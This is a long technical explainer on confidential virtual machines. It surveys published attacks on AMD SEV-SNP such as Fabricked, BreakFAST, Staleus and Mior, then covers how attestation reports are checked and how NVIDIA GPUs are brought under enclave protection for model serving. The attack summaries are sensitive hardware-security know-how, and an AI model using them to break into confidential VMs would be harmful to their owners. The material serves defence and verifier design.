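In one of two attacks tested on a Zen 5 processor, Schlüter and colleagues switched on debugging for a confidential VM whose owner had forbidden it, which lets the host read and change the VM's memory. The setting is in an encrypted record, so they could only scramble it and check the result. Each attempt had a one-half chance of success, so the expected number of attempts was two. Over 1,006 experiments, the attack took 1.97 attempts and 1.59 milliseconds on average. The VM could not detect failed attempts.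 Since the change comes after attestation, a remote party that checked the guest policy at startup would have seen debugging switched off.

Researchers started a modified VM and replaced its stored measurement with that of a harmless VM. The chip then signed a report containing the wrong measurement every time. Enclave A's host could use the same attack to run server code that copies every record to a log, and enclave B would still receive a genuine signature over the measurement it expected.

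Two faults together made this possible. The secure processor did not check that the boot firmware had locked the fabric's configuration, and the fabric applied its device rules to the secure processor's memory writes before its memory rules. The team proposed that the secure processor check or set the lock before turning on SEV-SNP. They could not tell whether correcting the routing would require a new chip. They informed AMD in August 2025 and published in April 2026. Tom's Hardware reports that AMD's advisory also lists firmware updates for Zen 3 and Zen 4, which the team could not test because they had no suitable motherboard.

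Some motherboards accept only boot firmware signed by their maker. Schlüter and colleagues argue that this does not rule out the attack, because the protection is separate from SEV-SNP and large cloud providers often have their own custom motherboards.

*BREAKFAST* (Giersfeld, Schlüter and Shinde, 2026) describes an attack that requires control of only the hypervisor. The hypervisor makes the addresses of internal chip components overlap with memory that the secure processor is about to use, which causes the secure processor to change settings the hypervisor has no right to change. This is a confused-deputy attack, in which a privileged component uses its privileges on behalf of someone who lacks them. The attack turned off the RMP checks on devices, after which a graphics card under the hypervisor's control could write to protected memory.

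The attack worked on Zen 4 and Zen 5. Turning off the checks took 133 milliseconds on average, once per boot. Across 100,000 trials, switching on debugging took 3.2 milliseconds on average, and replacing a measurement took 1.1 milliseconds. Every trial succeeded, and the attackers needed no prior knowledge of the victim. They could also restore the original record afterward, leaving almost no trace. Suggested fixes include giving the secure processor fewer privileges for routine requests and locking the component addresses before any untrusted code runs. The researchers could not test these because only AMD can change the parts involved. According to the team's own page, XCA's *BreakFAST* (2026), the researchers told AMD in September 2025, and the embargo ended on 12 May 2026 with an AMD bulletin and two CVE numbers.

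**Staleus.** When the secure processor uses memory, the chip normally first checks whether a core's cache holds a newer copy of the data. Schlüter and Shinde (2026), in *STALEUS*, showed that a hypervisor could disable this check by changing one setting. The secure processor then read outdated values, and old data from a core's cache could later overwrite what the secure processor had written. Like CacheWarp, the attack exploited a difference between cache and memory, but its target was the secure processor, which enforces the rules. Schlüter and Shinde used it to switch on debugging in a fully attested VM, inject code and bias the Linux kernel's random-number generator. XCA's *Staleus* (2026) gives a success rate of 100 percent on Zen 4 and Zen 5. AMD learned of the flaw in September 2025 and has issued an advisory.

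**Mior.** The newest of these attacks became widely known in November 2026. As in Fabricked, the ETH Zurich team diverted the secure processor's writes during setup, but this time to a graphics card's memory. The researchers believe the secure processor reads the values back to check them, and the card could return the correct ones. XCA's *Mior* (2026) describes the attack as software-only, though it needs a device such as a graphics card in the server and control of the hypervisor and boot firmware.

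Enabling debugging worked in all 1,000 attempts on a Zen 5 chip, and the researchers also forged a measurement. They consider Zen 3 and Zen 4 potentially affected but have not tested them. Both demonstrations succeeded with ciphertext hiding turned on, as expected, because the debug commands make the secure processor do the decrypting. A server patched against Fabricked was still vulnerable to Mior. AMD lists secure-processor firmware dated 12 August 2026 and, according to The Hacker News, planned to send platform firmware to server makers in December.

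### The cases compared

| Attack | Processors | Access needed | Result | Repair |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HyperTheft (2024) | Those without ciphertext hiding | Hypervisor | Recovered a neural network's weights | Ciphertext hiding, optional, from Zen 5 |
| CacheWarp (2023) | Zen 1–3 | Hypervisor | Login without a password, administrator rights | Microcode for Zen 3, November 2023 |
| Heckler (2024) | SEV-SNP and Intel TDX | Hypervisor | Bypassed password checks | Linux kernel, December 2023 |
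| Microcode signature flaw (2025) | Zen 1–4 | Host administrator | Processor accepted forged microcode | Microcode and firmware, disclosed February 2025 |
| StackWarp (2026) | Zen 1–5 | Hypervisor, SMT on | RSA-2048 key from one faulty signature | Microcode, July and October 2025 |
| Fabricked (2026) | Zen 5 tested, updates also for Zen 3 and 4 | Hypervisor and boot firmware | Memory access in 1.59 ms, forged measurement | Firmware, flaw public April 2026 |
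| BreakFAST (2026) | Zen 4 and 5 | Hypervisor | Memory access in 3.2 ms, forged measurement | AMD bulletin, May 2026 |
| Staleus (2026) | Zen 4 and 5 | Hypervisor | Memory access, 100% success | AMD advisory, flaw reported September 2025 |
| Mior (2026) | Zen 5 tested | Hypervisor, boot firmware, a PCIe device | Memory access in 1,000 of 1,000 attempts, forged measurement | Firmware, August 2026, more planned for December |
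| Skyfall (2026) | AMD EPYC | Hypervisor | Registers and a disk-encryption key | Microcode, August 2026, more planned for November |

### Refusing unpatched machines

AMD has issued a patch or an advisory for most of these flaws, but the host's operator decides whether to install any patch. An operator who wants to read a customer's data can keep the old version. The customer can refuse to send secrets to such a machine, but this requires an appraisal policy that sets minimums for the firmware and microcode versions in the chip's attestation report.

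Checking versions helps even against attacks that forge measurements. In the Fabricked, BreakFAST and Mior demonstrations, the attackers replaced the measurement but not the version numbers, and the key that signs the report depends on those versions. Enclave B can therefore reject an outdated machine before it checks the measurement. B must also check that A's guest policy forbids debugging and, if B's owner worries about StackWarp or HyperTheft, that it forbids SMT and requires ciphertext hiding.

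This defence depends on the chip's secrets not leaking. Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, report a software-only attack that extracts the root seed of the signing key from Zen 3 processors. AMD derives a different key from this seed for each set of firmware versions, so that a machine running old firmware cannot pass for an updated one. An attacker with the seed can also derive the key for the newest firmware and sign a report that makes the machine look fully patched. Updating the firmware afterwards does not make the seed secret again, so a cautious relying party would have to stop accepting that chip.

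Version checks also don't protect against flaws that are not yet public. Fabricked stayed under embargo for about eight months and BreakFAST for more than seven. Until a fix arrived, a machine with the latest firmware would have passed any version check and still been vulnerable. Schlüter and colleagues point out that cloud providers have to hear about a flaw before their customers in order to patch it, but the provider is one of the parties the technology is supposed to guard against. For Fabricked, the researchers told only AMD and left any further disclosure to the company.

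The long list of AMD flaws does not show that Intel's TDX is safer. AMD has published much of its firmware source code, which helped the ETH Zurich researchers find these problems. Schlüter and colleagues also considered Intel at first, but gave up because its configuration checks are proprietary and undocumented. They cite a Google Project Zero review that found no weakness in TDX against malicious boot firmware, though the reviewers also complained about the lack of specifications and source code. Staleus does not apply to TDX, which has no separate secure processor as its root of trust.

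## How does the chip attest to what it launched?

The host loads the first software into a confidential VM, and SEV-SNP does not force it to load the right software. The secure processor records what the host loaded and signs that record on request, and whoever receives the record decides whether to trust the VM. Powell describes this as delaying the security decision and delegating it to the guest's owner. If the host loads a tampered image, the VM still runs, but nobody should send it secrets.

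### The launch, page by page

Suppose the host is starting enclave B from the image that the organisation supplied. It gives the secure processor's firmware a series of commands:

1. The host opens the launch and passes in the guest policy. The firmware binds the policy to the VM and starts a digest, a running hash of everything the host is about to load.
2. The host adds the VM's first pages, which normally hold its boot firmware and the starting register values of each virtual processor. The firmware folds each page into the digest.
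3. The host adds two special pages. The secrets page receives keys that the VM will use to contact the secure processor. The CPUID page holds the hypervisor's description of the processor, which the firmware checks for out-of-range values.
4. The host closes the launch. The firmware stores the final digest as the launch measurement, and only then can the host run the VM.

Powell gives the hashing in step 2, slightly simplified, as:

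new digest = H(old digest ‖ page ‖ page metadata)

H is SHA-384, so the measurement is 48 bytes long. The metadata includes the page's type and guest address, so the same pages at different addresses produce a different measurement. Each virtual processor adds a page of register values, so an organisation that runs enclave B with two different numbers of virtual processors needs two reference values. The firmware leaves the contents of the secrets page out of the digest, since its keys differ at every launch.

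When the host finishes the launch, it can also supply HOST_DATA, a 32-byte value that the firmware copies, without interpreting it, into every later report about the VM. A malicious host can write anything there, so the field helps only if somebody compares it with an expected value. Edgeless Systems' *AMD SEV-SNP attestation* describes how Contrast, the company's system for running containers in confidential VMs, stores the hash of a policy in this field. The policy limits what the host may ask the VM to do. The same field could hold a hash that identifies the peer an enclave should accept.

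The other optional item is the ID block, in which the guest's owner states the expected measurement, the required policy and identifying details of the image, such as its version number. The owner signs the block with an ID key. If the signature, measurement or policy does not match, the firmware refuses to finish the launch. A hostile host can leave the block out, but then the digest of the owner's key will be missing from the report. With an ID block, a verifier can accept any image the owner has signed instead of keeping a list of measurements, but it then depends on the owner to keep the key safe.

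Edgeless Systems wanted signed ID blocks without holding a key that its customers would have to trust. Contrast therefore fixes the signature at a constant value and computes the public key that makes this signature valid for a given block. Nobody knows the matching private key, so nobody can sign another block with it. The key's digest in the report therefore identifies one policy and one measurement.

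### Requesting a report

Enclave B can request a report at any time while it is running. The request passes through the hypervisor, so B encrypts and authenticates it with a key from the secrets page. The hypervisor passes the request to the secure processor and returns an encrypted reply. The hypervisor can drop these messages but cannot read or alter them. Each of the four privilege levels has its own key, and the firmware counts the messages sent with each key, which prevents the host from replaying old ones.

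B's request includes the 64 bytes for REPORT_DATA. The firmware adds information about the VM and the machine, then signs the first 672 bytes of the 1,184-byte report. B can send the report over an open network because changing a byte invalidates the signature.

Newer firmware also lets the host request a report about B without B's involvement. The firmware then fills REPORT_DATA with zeros, so the host cannot get a hash of its own key signed. According to AMD, the host can also switch off signing for the whole machine, which leaves zeros in place of the report's signature. A verifier has to reject both kinds of report.

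### The fields that matter

| Field | Contents | What checking it rules out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MEASUREMENT | Final digest of the launch | Different starting software or layout |
| POLICY | The guest policy set at launch | Debugging, or a migration agent, that the verifier does not allow |
| VMPL | Privilege level for which the VM requested the report | An ordinary kernel posing as the guard program above it |
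| REPORT_DATA | 64 bytes from the guest | An old report, or one made for another key |
| HOST_DATA | 32 bytes from the host at launch | An unexpected launch configuration |
| ID_KEY_DIGEST | Hash of the key that signed the ID block | An image the owner did not sign |
| REPORTED_TCB, COMMITTED_TCB, LAUNCH_TCB | Firmware and microcode versions | Versions with known flaws |
| PLATFORM_INFO | Machine settings such as SMT and ciphertext hiding | A machine configured less safely than the verifier requires |
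| CHIP_ID | Identifier of the processor | A certificate that belongs to another chip |
| REPORT_ID | Identifier of this running VM | A second copy of the VM posing as the first |

The report contains several sets of version numbers because a host can install new firmware provisionally, while its VMs keep running, and return to the old version if something breaks. The current version is therefore weak evidence, since a host could install patched firmware, let a verifier see it and then roll back. The committed version is the lowest the host can return to. The reported version, which determines the signing key, can be lower still, because the host may keep presenting an old version until its customers have fetched certificates for the new one.

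Powell suggests checking the committed version for known vulnerabilities. Applying the same minimum to the reported version is safer, because a false reported version would not match the signing key. However, the verifier will then reject some patched machines whose hosts have not yet finished an upgrade. Checking the launch version also helps, because if enclave B started under vulnerable firmware, someone may have tampered with it before the host installed the fix.

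Version numbers do not always show whether a particular fix is active. Sampat's Linux kernel patch *Introduce SNP_VERIFY_MITIGATION command* supports a command, from revision 1.58 of AMD's firmware specification, that lets the host query and start individual mitigations. The same revision adds two fields to the report, one for the mitigations in force at launch and one for those in force now, according to NewReleases' *github google/go-sev-guest v0.14.0*, a copy of the release notes for Google's report-checking library.

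### The signing key and its certificates

The secure processor signs reports with the Versioned Chip Endorsement Key (VCEK), which it derives from the chip's secret and these version numbers:

VCEK = KDF(chip secret; boot loader, secure processor OS, SNP firmware, microcode)

A key derivation function (KDF) turns a secret and some labels into a new key. Zen 5 adds a fifth version number. Firmware can also compute the keys for versions older than its own, which lets a VM recover data it encrypted before an update. The firmware cannot compute the keys for newer versions.

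AMD's *Versioned Chip Endorsement Key (VCEK) Certificate and KDS Interface Specification* (2025) sets out a certificate chain with the AMD Root Key (ARK) as the root and the AMD SEV Key (ASK) as the intermediate key. Most processor products have their own root and intermediate keys. The VCEK certificate contains the chip's identifier and the version numbers, which a verifier compares with the CHIP_ID and REPORTED_TCB fields.

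AMD's Key Distribution Service (KDS) generates these certificates on demand and serves them over the web. Each request specifies the chip and the versions. The KDS also issues certificates for firmware that AMD has not yet released, so that operators can fetch them before an upgrade. A certificate for a patched version therefore proves nothing about a machine without a signature from the matching key.

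Fetching a certificate for every connection would be slow, and the KDS limits repeated requests. The host can instead store the certificates and pass them to the VM with the report. This is safe because a host that alters a certificate breaks AMD's signature on it. But the root certificate is self-signed, and anyone can make one, so a verifier has to obtain AMD's root independently of the host it is checking. Contrast's command-line tool has the root and intermediate certificates built in.

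AMD also publishes a list of revoked certificates. Such lists normally identify a certificate by its issuer and serial number, but AMD's specification gives every VCEK certificate the serial number zero. The list therefore seems unable to single out one chip, so a verifier would have to keep its own list of chip identifiers to refuse a chip whose key has leaked.

### The cloud provider's alternative

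A cloud provider can use a Versioned Loaded Endorsement Key (VLEK) instead. AMD keeps a secret seed for each provider that enrols. When the provider asks for a key for one of its machines, the KDS derives the key from that seed and the firmware versions, encrypts it so that only that chip can use it, and sends it to the provider to load. AMD's *Versioned Loaded Endorsement Key (VLEK) Certificate Definition* (2023) specifies a separate intermediate key for VLEK certificates and an identifier for the provider.

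AWS's *Attest an Amazon EC2 instance with AMD SEV-SNP* says that Amazon's cloud uses the VCEK for customers who rent a whole server and the VLEK for those who share one. A VLEK signature shows enclave A that B runs on a genuine AMD chip that Amazon has enrolled. A stranger who buys an AMD server cannot get such a signature from it. However, the VLEK's derivation depends on the provider and firmware versions but not on the chip, so machines with the same firmware at the same provider share a signing key. A stolen VLEK would therefore let the thief sign for any of the provider's machines at that version, whereas a stolen VCEK compromises evidence from one chip.

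### Enclave A appraises enclave B

Suppose the company behind enclave A wants its model to answer only the client program it has reviewed, since a modified client could send questions in bulk to copy the model's behaviour. A has sent B a nonce and received B's report, B's public key and two certificates, for the VCEK and for the ASK. A's own image includes AMD's root certificate, the reference values and a policy. A then makes these checks:

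1. Find the processor family and read the report in the right layout. Zen 5 orders the version numbers differently from Zen 3 and Zen 4, so the wrong layout would yield meaningless versions. Reject a report with no signature.
2. Follow the certificates from the VCEK to the stored root, and consult AMD's revocation list.
3. Compare the chip identifier and versions in the VCEK certificate with those in the report.
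4. Verify the report's signature with the public key in that certificate. Only now can A rely on the report's other fields.
5. Hash the nonce and B's public key, and compare the result with REPORT_DATA.
6. Compare the reported, committed and launch versions with A's minimums.
7. Check that the guest policy forbids debugging and migration agents, and that the policy and PLATFORM_INFO meet A's other requirements, such as SMT off.
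8. Check that the privilege level is the expected one, usually VMPL0.
9. Compare the measurement with the reference values, and HOST_DATA or the ID key digest too if the design uses them.

If every check passes, A accepts B's public key for the connection. A checks the firmware version before the measurement because unpatched firmware can let a host forge the measurement. In practice A would perform all nine checks and should end the connection if any of them fails.

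Suppose B's host launches the organisation's exact image but sets the debug bit in the guest policy. The policy is not part of the launch digest, so the measurement matches the reference value. The chip is genuine, its firmware is up to date, and B itself requests the report and puts the right hashes in REPORT_DATA, so only the POLICY field differs. If A doesn't check that field, it accepts B, and the host can then use AMD's debug command to decrypt B's memory, read the private key for the connection and query the model as if it were B.

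A developer could easily make this mistake by following published instructions. *SEV-SNP Platform Attestation Using VirTEE/SEV*, an AMD guide (Dewey and Gonzalez Villalobos, 2023), lists steps to check the certificates, versions, chip identifier and signature. The AWS steps also end with the signature, though the page adds that customers can use the measurement to validate the boot code. Both sets of steps show that a real AMD chip produced the report. Neither checks the debug bit, and also comparing measurements would not catch this case.

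Verifiers also have to decide how strict to be about less clear-cut settings. Contrast's policy forbids debugging and migration agents, but it allows SMT and does not require ciphertext hiding, the settings that matter for StackWarp and HyperTheft. Requiring ciphertext hiding would exclude every server older than Zen 5, so leaving it optional may be reasonable for a product that has to run on its customers' hardware. A company protecting model weights might want a stricter policy.

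### From the first page to the application

The launch measurement normally covers little more than the guest's boot firmware and its initial registers. The kernel, disk and application load later from storage the host controls, so enclave A could confirm that B started with the right firmware and still be talking to an application the host has replaced.

*SNPGuard*, an open-source tool for SEV-SNP by Wilke and Scopelliti, extends the launch measurement to cover the kernel, the kernel's command line and the initial RAM disk, a small file system that the kernel uses while starting. Before the launch, the host hashes all three and writes the hashes into the boot firmware's image, which is part of the measurement. When the firmware runs inside the VM, it hashes the three components again and stops the boot if any hash differs. If the host writes false hashes to pass this check, the measurement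 changes.

The disk needs another step, because hashing all of it at every start would be slow. Linux's dm-verity feature divides the disk into blocks, hashes each block and combines the hashes into a tree with a single root hash. Wilke and Scopelliti put the root hash on the kernel's command line, which the measurement already covers. The kernel checks each block's hash as it reads the block and halts if the hash doesn't match. One measurement in the report therefore covers the firmware, the kernel and every file on the disk, including the application.

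A disk under dm-verity is read-only, so the tool keeps folders that must change in the VM's encrypted memory, where their contents vanish at shutdown. The disk is also unencrypted, so it cannot hold secrets. For a confidential disk, the tool uses ordinary disk encryption and pauses the boot to fetch the key:

1. The owner sends a nonce.
2. The VM generates a key pair for Diffie-Hellman, a method by which two parties agree on a shared secret over an open line, and puts the nonce and its public key in REPORT_DATA.
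3. The owner checks the report, computes the shared secret and uses it to encrypt the disk key.
4. The VM decrypts the disk key, unlocks the disk and continues to boot.

The VM does not check who the owner is. Wilke and Scopelliti argue that the owner proves its identity by supplying the right disk key. That protects the owner's disk, but it does not help a peer such as enclave A, because a host could attach its own disk and supply the key for it. The measurement would be the same, since it covers only the stages before the disk is unlocked. If A needs to know which application B runs, B has to use dm-verity or record a hash of what it unlocked.

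A virtual TPM can keep such a record through a process called measured boot. As each stage loads the next, it sends a hash to the virtual TPM, which uses the hash to update registers that software can extend but not rewrite. On request, the virtual TPM signs the register values, and a verifier compares them with a log of what loaded.

The virtual TPM is software, so enclave A can't trust its signature until AMD's evidence covers it. With a Secure VM Service Module (SVSM), the guard program at VMPL0, the virtual TPM runs where the kernel can't access it. The SVSM requests a report and puts a hash of the virtual TPM's key in REPORT_DATA. Enclave A then checks AMD's report for the SVSM and the virtual TPM's signature for everything above it. The privilege-level check is needed because an attacker who controls B's kernel at VMPL1 could request a genuine report containing a hash of a fake TPM's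 key. The measurement would match, but the firmware will not put VMPL0 in a report requested with the kernel's own key.

Microsoft's Azure uses the same kind of layering. Its confidential VMs produce signed TPM registers and event logs on top of the AMD or Intel evidence, according to *TrustMee* (Sadri Sinaki, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026). Wilke and Scopelliti object that the software behind Azure's attestation is proprietary, which partly defeats the purpose of a TEE.

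### Intel TDX quotes

Intel calls its evidence a quote and produces it in two steps. A TDX guest first obtains a local report, which includes 64 bytes of the guest's choice. The processor authenticates this with a key, so that only the same machine can verify the report. The quoting enclave, a small SGX enclave from Intel, then verifies the report and signs a version for remote parties, so TDX users also depend on SGX. Intel certifies the quoting enclave's key through a Provisioning Certification Key (PCK) specific to that processor.

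| | AMD SEV-SNP report | Intel TDX quote |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Signer | Secure processor | Quoting enclave |
| Certificate | VCEK or VLEK, up to AMD's root | PCK, up to Intel's root |
| Launch measurement | MEASUREMENT | MRTD |
| Later boot stages | Hashes in the boot firmware, or a virtual TPM | Four registers that the guest extends (RTMRs) |
| Value chosen by the host | HOST_DATA, 32 bytes | MRCONFIGID, 48 bytes |
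| Value chosen by the guest | REPORT_DATA, 64 bytes | REPORTDATA, 64 bytes |
| Debug setting | Guest policy | Guest attributes |

TDX has measured boot built in, since its runtime registers serve some of the functions of a virtual TPM. AMD and Intel also handle old firmware differently. An AMD verifier compares version numbers with minimums it has chosen. An Intel verifier uses collateral, a set of signed files from Intel that includes revocation lists and a table showing which versions are up to date, so the verifier doesn't have to follow security bulletins. But collateral expires, and an enclave that gets the time from its host cannot be sure the collateral is current. A hostile host could supply old collateral in which a vulnerable version is still listed as up to date. Setting minimum versions in the enclave's own policy would prevent this.

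If enclave A runs on AMD and enclave B on Intel, each needs the other vendor's root certificate, code to read the other's evidence format and a policy for the other's settings. Each also needs reference values for the other's platform, because the same application software produces different measurements on each. In tests by Sadri Sinaki and colleagues, a verification request with its supporting certificates took 5,634 bytes for AMD's SEV-SNP and 28,918 for Intel's TDX. Both platforms bind evidence to a key in the same way, using a 64-byte field for a hash.

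Standards help only a little. *CoRIM profile for AMD SEV-SNP ATTESTATION_REPORT* (Glaze, 2025), an internet draft, defines a common format for the reference values and keys that an SEV-SNP verifier needs. AMD's and Intel's native evidence formats do not change, so every verifier still needs a parser for each.

### Evidence that comes with its own verification code

Parsers are themselves a security risk because they read input from a party the verifier does not yet trust, often using large C or C++ libraries in which memory errors are easy to make. Trustee, an open-source verifier, has 11 such modules, and a bug in one can compromise its verdicts on every platform. When enclave A does its own verification, the parsers run next to the company's model weights.

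TrustMee, which Sadri Sinaki and colleagues built on top of Trustee, moves this code into the evidence. The attester sends its report together with a verification component or the component's name. The component is a program in WebAssembly, a portable format that browsers also use to run untrusted code in a sandbox. The verifier hashes the component, checks any signature on it and runs it with a limit on computation. It gives network access only to components from signers it trusts. The component parses the report, checks the certificates and returns the report's contents in a common form, which the verifier compares with its policy and reference values.

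An attester that chooses the component that checks its report could choose a malicious one that returns the expected measurement whatever the report contains. TrustMee therefore has the verifier appraise the component too, using a policy that lists the component hashes or signers it accepts. The verifier must select that policy without relying on anything the component returns, or results from a component written for one platform could be accepted for another. The verifier must still trust the component's author, since an approved component with a logic error will give wrong results for its own platform, but the sandbox confines the damage to that platform.

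With the component already in memory, checking SEV-SNP evidence took 3.67 times as long as in Trustee's native code. When the verifier did the cryptography outside the sandbox, the check took 1.47 times as long as in native code, a difference of less than 3 milliseconds. The TDX component was 3.3 percent faster than Trustee's existing module, but only because it used a better library. It took 3.17 times as long as the same library in native code. Compiling a component for the first time added about half a second for SEV-SNP and a quarter of a second for TDX. Sending a component with the evidence added 3 to 4 megabytes.

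Sadri Sinaki and colleagues ran these tests on an ordinary server. Inside enclave A, the WebAssembly runtime would become part of the trusted computing base, and its compiler has had two known flaws that could let code escape the sandbox. The researchers suggest using native code for a few common platforms and components for the rest. For a fixed pair of one AMD and one Intel enclave, two small native parsers may well be simpler. TrustMee is more useful when an enclave must accept peers whose hardware the enclave's developers did not foresee.

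## How is an AI model on a GPU brought under the same protection?

An attestation report from AMD or Intel covers a virtual machine and the memory that its processor encrypts. Most of a large language model's computation happens outside that memory, on a graphics processor (GPU) with its own memory. If enclave A ran the company's model on an ordinary GPU, the host could read the weights and the organisation's questions from the GPU's memory or from PCIe, which connects a processor to its devices.

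An enclave can protect its disk and network traffic by encrypting data before it leaves private memory, but this is not enough for a GPU, which has to compute on the unencrypted values. The GPU therefore has to join the enclave's trusted computing base, and a remote party needs evidence about both the GPU and the processor.

### NVIDIA's confidential computing mode

NVIDIA introduced the first commercial version of this protection for GPUs with its Hopper generation, which includes the H100. Much of the software is closed, and the company has published few details. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, reconstructed the design by monitoring NVIDIA's drivers on an AMD server with SEV-SNP and comparing the results with the company's patents.

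The mode works only with a confidential VM. The host assigns a GPU to the VM, and NVIDIA's driver runs inside the VM, out of the host's reach. The driver and the GPU then set up the protection:

1. Small security processors on the GPU check NVIDIA's signatures on the firmware before running it, so the host cannot install its own.
2. The driver opens a session with the GPU using the Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM), an industry standard for authenticating a device and agreeing on a shared secret. Both sides derive a separate key from that secret for each kind of traffic, 44 keys in all on an H100.
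3. A firewall on the GPU blocks the host from most of the control registers and from the protected region of GPU memory, which will hold the model.
4. Software inside the VM checks the GPU's evidence and, if it is satisfactory, marks the GPU as ready for work.

Gu and colleagues tested the firewall by reading all 4.2 million register addresses in the range it guards. With the mode on, 99.78 percent returned zero, but 1,042 still returned a value. NVIDIA does not document what most of these registers do, so outsiders cannot tell whether any of them matters.

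The GPU cannot read the VM's private memory, so all data passes through a staging buffer in shared memory, which the host can also read. When enclave A gives the GPU a prompt, software in the VM encrypts it with a session key, adds an authentication tag and copies the result to the staging buffer. A copy engine on the GPU fetches the data, checks the tag and decrypts the prompt into the protected region. The answer returns the same way. Each channel changes a counter with every message, so the GPU rejects an old message that the host plays back. Programs that use the GPU need no changes.

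The H100 does not encrypt data in its GPU memory. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) counts this as a weakness compared with processors, which do encrypt their memory. The memory chips are inside the GPU package, and NVIDIA's threat model excludes attacks that open the package to probe them.

The GPU's protection is no stronger than the VM's. The GPU driver in the VM holds the session keys, so an attacker who breaks into the VM can read whatever it exchanges with the GPU. Attacks such as Fabricked and BreakFAST, which give the host access to a VM's memory, therefore threaten the model on the GPU too.

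### The GPU's own report

NVIDIA burns a unique identity key into each GPU during manufacture. The GPU combines a secret with measurements of its firmware to derive an attestation key, much as an AMD chip derives its VCEK from its firmware versions. The identity key signs the certificate for the attestation key, and a chain of five certificates leads to NVIDIA's root.

The verifier usually runs inside the confidential VM. It gets most of the certificate chain from the GPU and the driver but uses its own copy of the root certificate, and it checks with an NVIDIA service whether the company has revoked any of the other certificates. It then requests the report, which contains 64 measurement records covering items such as firmware and configuration. NVIDIA publishes signed files of reference values for each driver and firmware version, and the verifier compares the measurements with these values.

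The reference values come from NVIDIA because NVIDIA wrote the software that the GPU measures. They do not cover the language model or the programs that run it, which the VM loads later. Enclave B can learn about those only from the VM's own measurement. The GPU's report also does not identify the VM using the GPU.

### Proving that the GPU belongs to the VM

Before enclave B sends any records, it must verify that A's VM is genuine, that the GPU is genuine and in confidential mode, and that A's VM is using that particular GPU. Checking the two reports separately establishes the first two facts but not the third.

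Suppose a service on A's host collects both reports and passes them to B. The host runs A's real image on a real AMD server but attaches a GPU with confidential mode switched off. It also keeps a genuine H100 on another server with the mode on. When B sends a nonce, the host gets a processor report from A and a GPU report from the other server. Both reports contain B's nonce and pass every check. B then sends its records to A, which passes them to a GPU whose memory the host can read.

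A's own software can prevent this by collecting the GPU report itself and including it in the processor's evidence:

1. B sends a nonce.
2. A's software uses the nonce to request a report from the GPU with which its driver has a session.
3. A checks that the GPU is genuine, that confidential mode is on and that the firmware is acceptable. If not, A stops.
4. A requests a processor report with REPORT_DATA = H(nonce ‖ A's public key ‖ GPU report). A SHA-512 hash fills the 64 bytes exactly.
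5. B checks the processor report, recomputes the hash and checks the GPU report too.

The hash proves that A's VM vouched for this GPU report, but not where the report came from. B has to infer the source from A's measurement, which identifies code that accepts reports only from the attached device. If A loads its GPU-checking tool from a disk that the measurement does not cover, the host can replace the tool, and B can no longer rely on the hash. An attacker who can forge the processor's report, for example with a key extracted through physical access, can also vouch for any GPU.

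The connection must also stay protected after the first check, because NVIDIA's threat model includes a host that detaches a GPU, attaches another or moves one between VMs. A replacement GPU doesn't have the old session keys, so A's driver would have to open a new session. A must then repeat the check, and should give B new evidence before accepting more records. On a server with eight GPUs, A has to check all eight, because an unchecked GPU would receive part of the model and of every prompt.

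Some systems already combine the GPU's evidence with the CPU's. *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (2026) describes a system that places the NVIDIA report and machine details in the user-data field of a TDX quote, presumably as a hash, since the field has only 64 bytes. *C8s* (2026) describes a system for clusters of confidential VMs, in which each machine's combined report includes the GPU's evidence. It supports both SEV-SNP and TDX.

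### What the host can still observe

Encryption hides the contents of the traffic between the VM and the GPU, but the host can still learn some things about it. Gu and colleagues examined the shared memory from the host's side and found that the driver encrypts its commands to the GPU but leaves the queue headers readable, so the host can see when the driver issues commands. The host might also be able to reorder, repeat or drop commands by changing the queue pointers, although it cannot forge them.

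Gu and colleagues also found that some transfers took measurably longer when they were larger, so timing could reveal their size. The commands that erase GPU memory are signed but not encrypted, and the signal that the erasure has finished is neither signed nor encrypted. The researchers could not examine the closed parts of CUDA, NVIDIA's programming platform, which handle the model's own data. They reported their findings to NVIDIA and recommended encrypting the metadata and making response times more uniform.

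A language model produces its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the serving software normally copies each token back to the VM. A host that watches the staging buffer or the network can therefore estimate an answer's length and speed. It can also estimate the approximate length of the question from the size of the incoming message. If enclave B always asks the same kind of question, an unusually long answer may reveal something about a person's record. B can pad its messages to a fixed size, and A can return the answer in one piece, though B then waits longer for it.

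In confidential mode, NVIDIA disables the GPU's detailed profiling tools and restricts its fine-grained timers. This removes one source of timing information but also makes performance problems harder to diagnose.

### Direct access to private memory

The staging buffer adds time and requires the driver's developers to decide what to encrypt. If they miss something, such as a queue header, it is exposed. Giving the GPU direct access to the VM's private memory, as with AMD's SEV-TIO, should avoid both problems.

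This approach needs support from the processor, the GPU and the operating system. The TEE Device Interface Security Protocol (TDISP) governs how a device joins a confidential VM, SPDM authenticates the device, and Integrity and Data Encryption (IDE) encrypts the PCIe link in hardware. Intel's counterpart to AMD's SEV-TIO is TDX Connect.

When a host assigns a GPU to a VM under this scheme, trusted software or firmware on the processor's side authenticates the GPU, collects its measurements and passes this evidence to the VM, which decides whether to accept the GPU. If the VM accepts, the unit that controls devices' access to memory lets that GPU access that VM's private pages. The processor's trusted components then enforce the connection between them, so enclave B depends less on A's software to enforce it. B still needs evidence that A accepted a genuine GPU.

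The software has lagged behind the hardware. AMD lists SEV-TIO for its EPYC 9005 processors, and NVIDIA planned support in Blackwell, the generation after Hopper. But according to Gu and colleagues, the release notes for NVIDIA's driver 590 listed only staging buffers for both generations. Linux gained initial support for link encryption and device authentication in version 6.19, in February 2026, with the rest due in later releases. In June 2026, Asad and Grunseid reported in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* that the necessary support was not yet shipping for their Intel server with B200 GPUs.

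### Links between GPUs

The largest models do not fit on one GPU, so they are split across several. The GPUs in a server exchange data over NVLink, NVIDIA's high-speed connection, often through switch chips. The H100 does not encrypt this traffic. NVIDIA's Protected PCIe mode lets one confidential VM use several H100s, but it encrypts only the traffic between the processor and the GPUs, because encryption would have slowed NVLink too much. Someone who can tap the links or the switches could read the data passing between the GPUs.

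Blackwell GPUs encrypt NVLink traffic. Asad and Grunseid tested four B200s and found that the encryption reduced the bandwidth of ordinary copies between GPUs by about 11 percent and raised the median delay for small writes from 3.7 to 14.5 microseconds.

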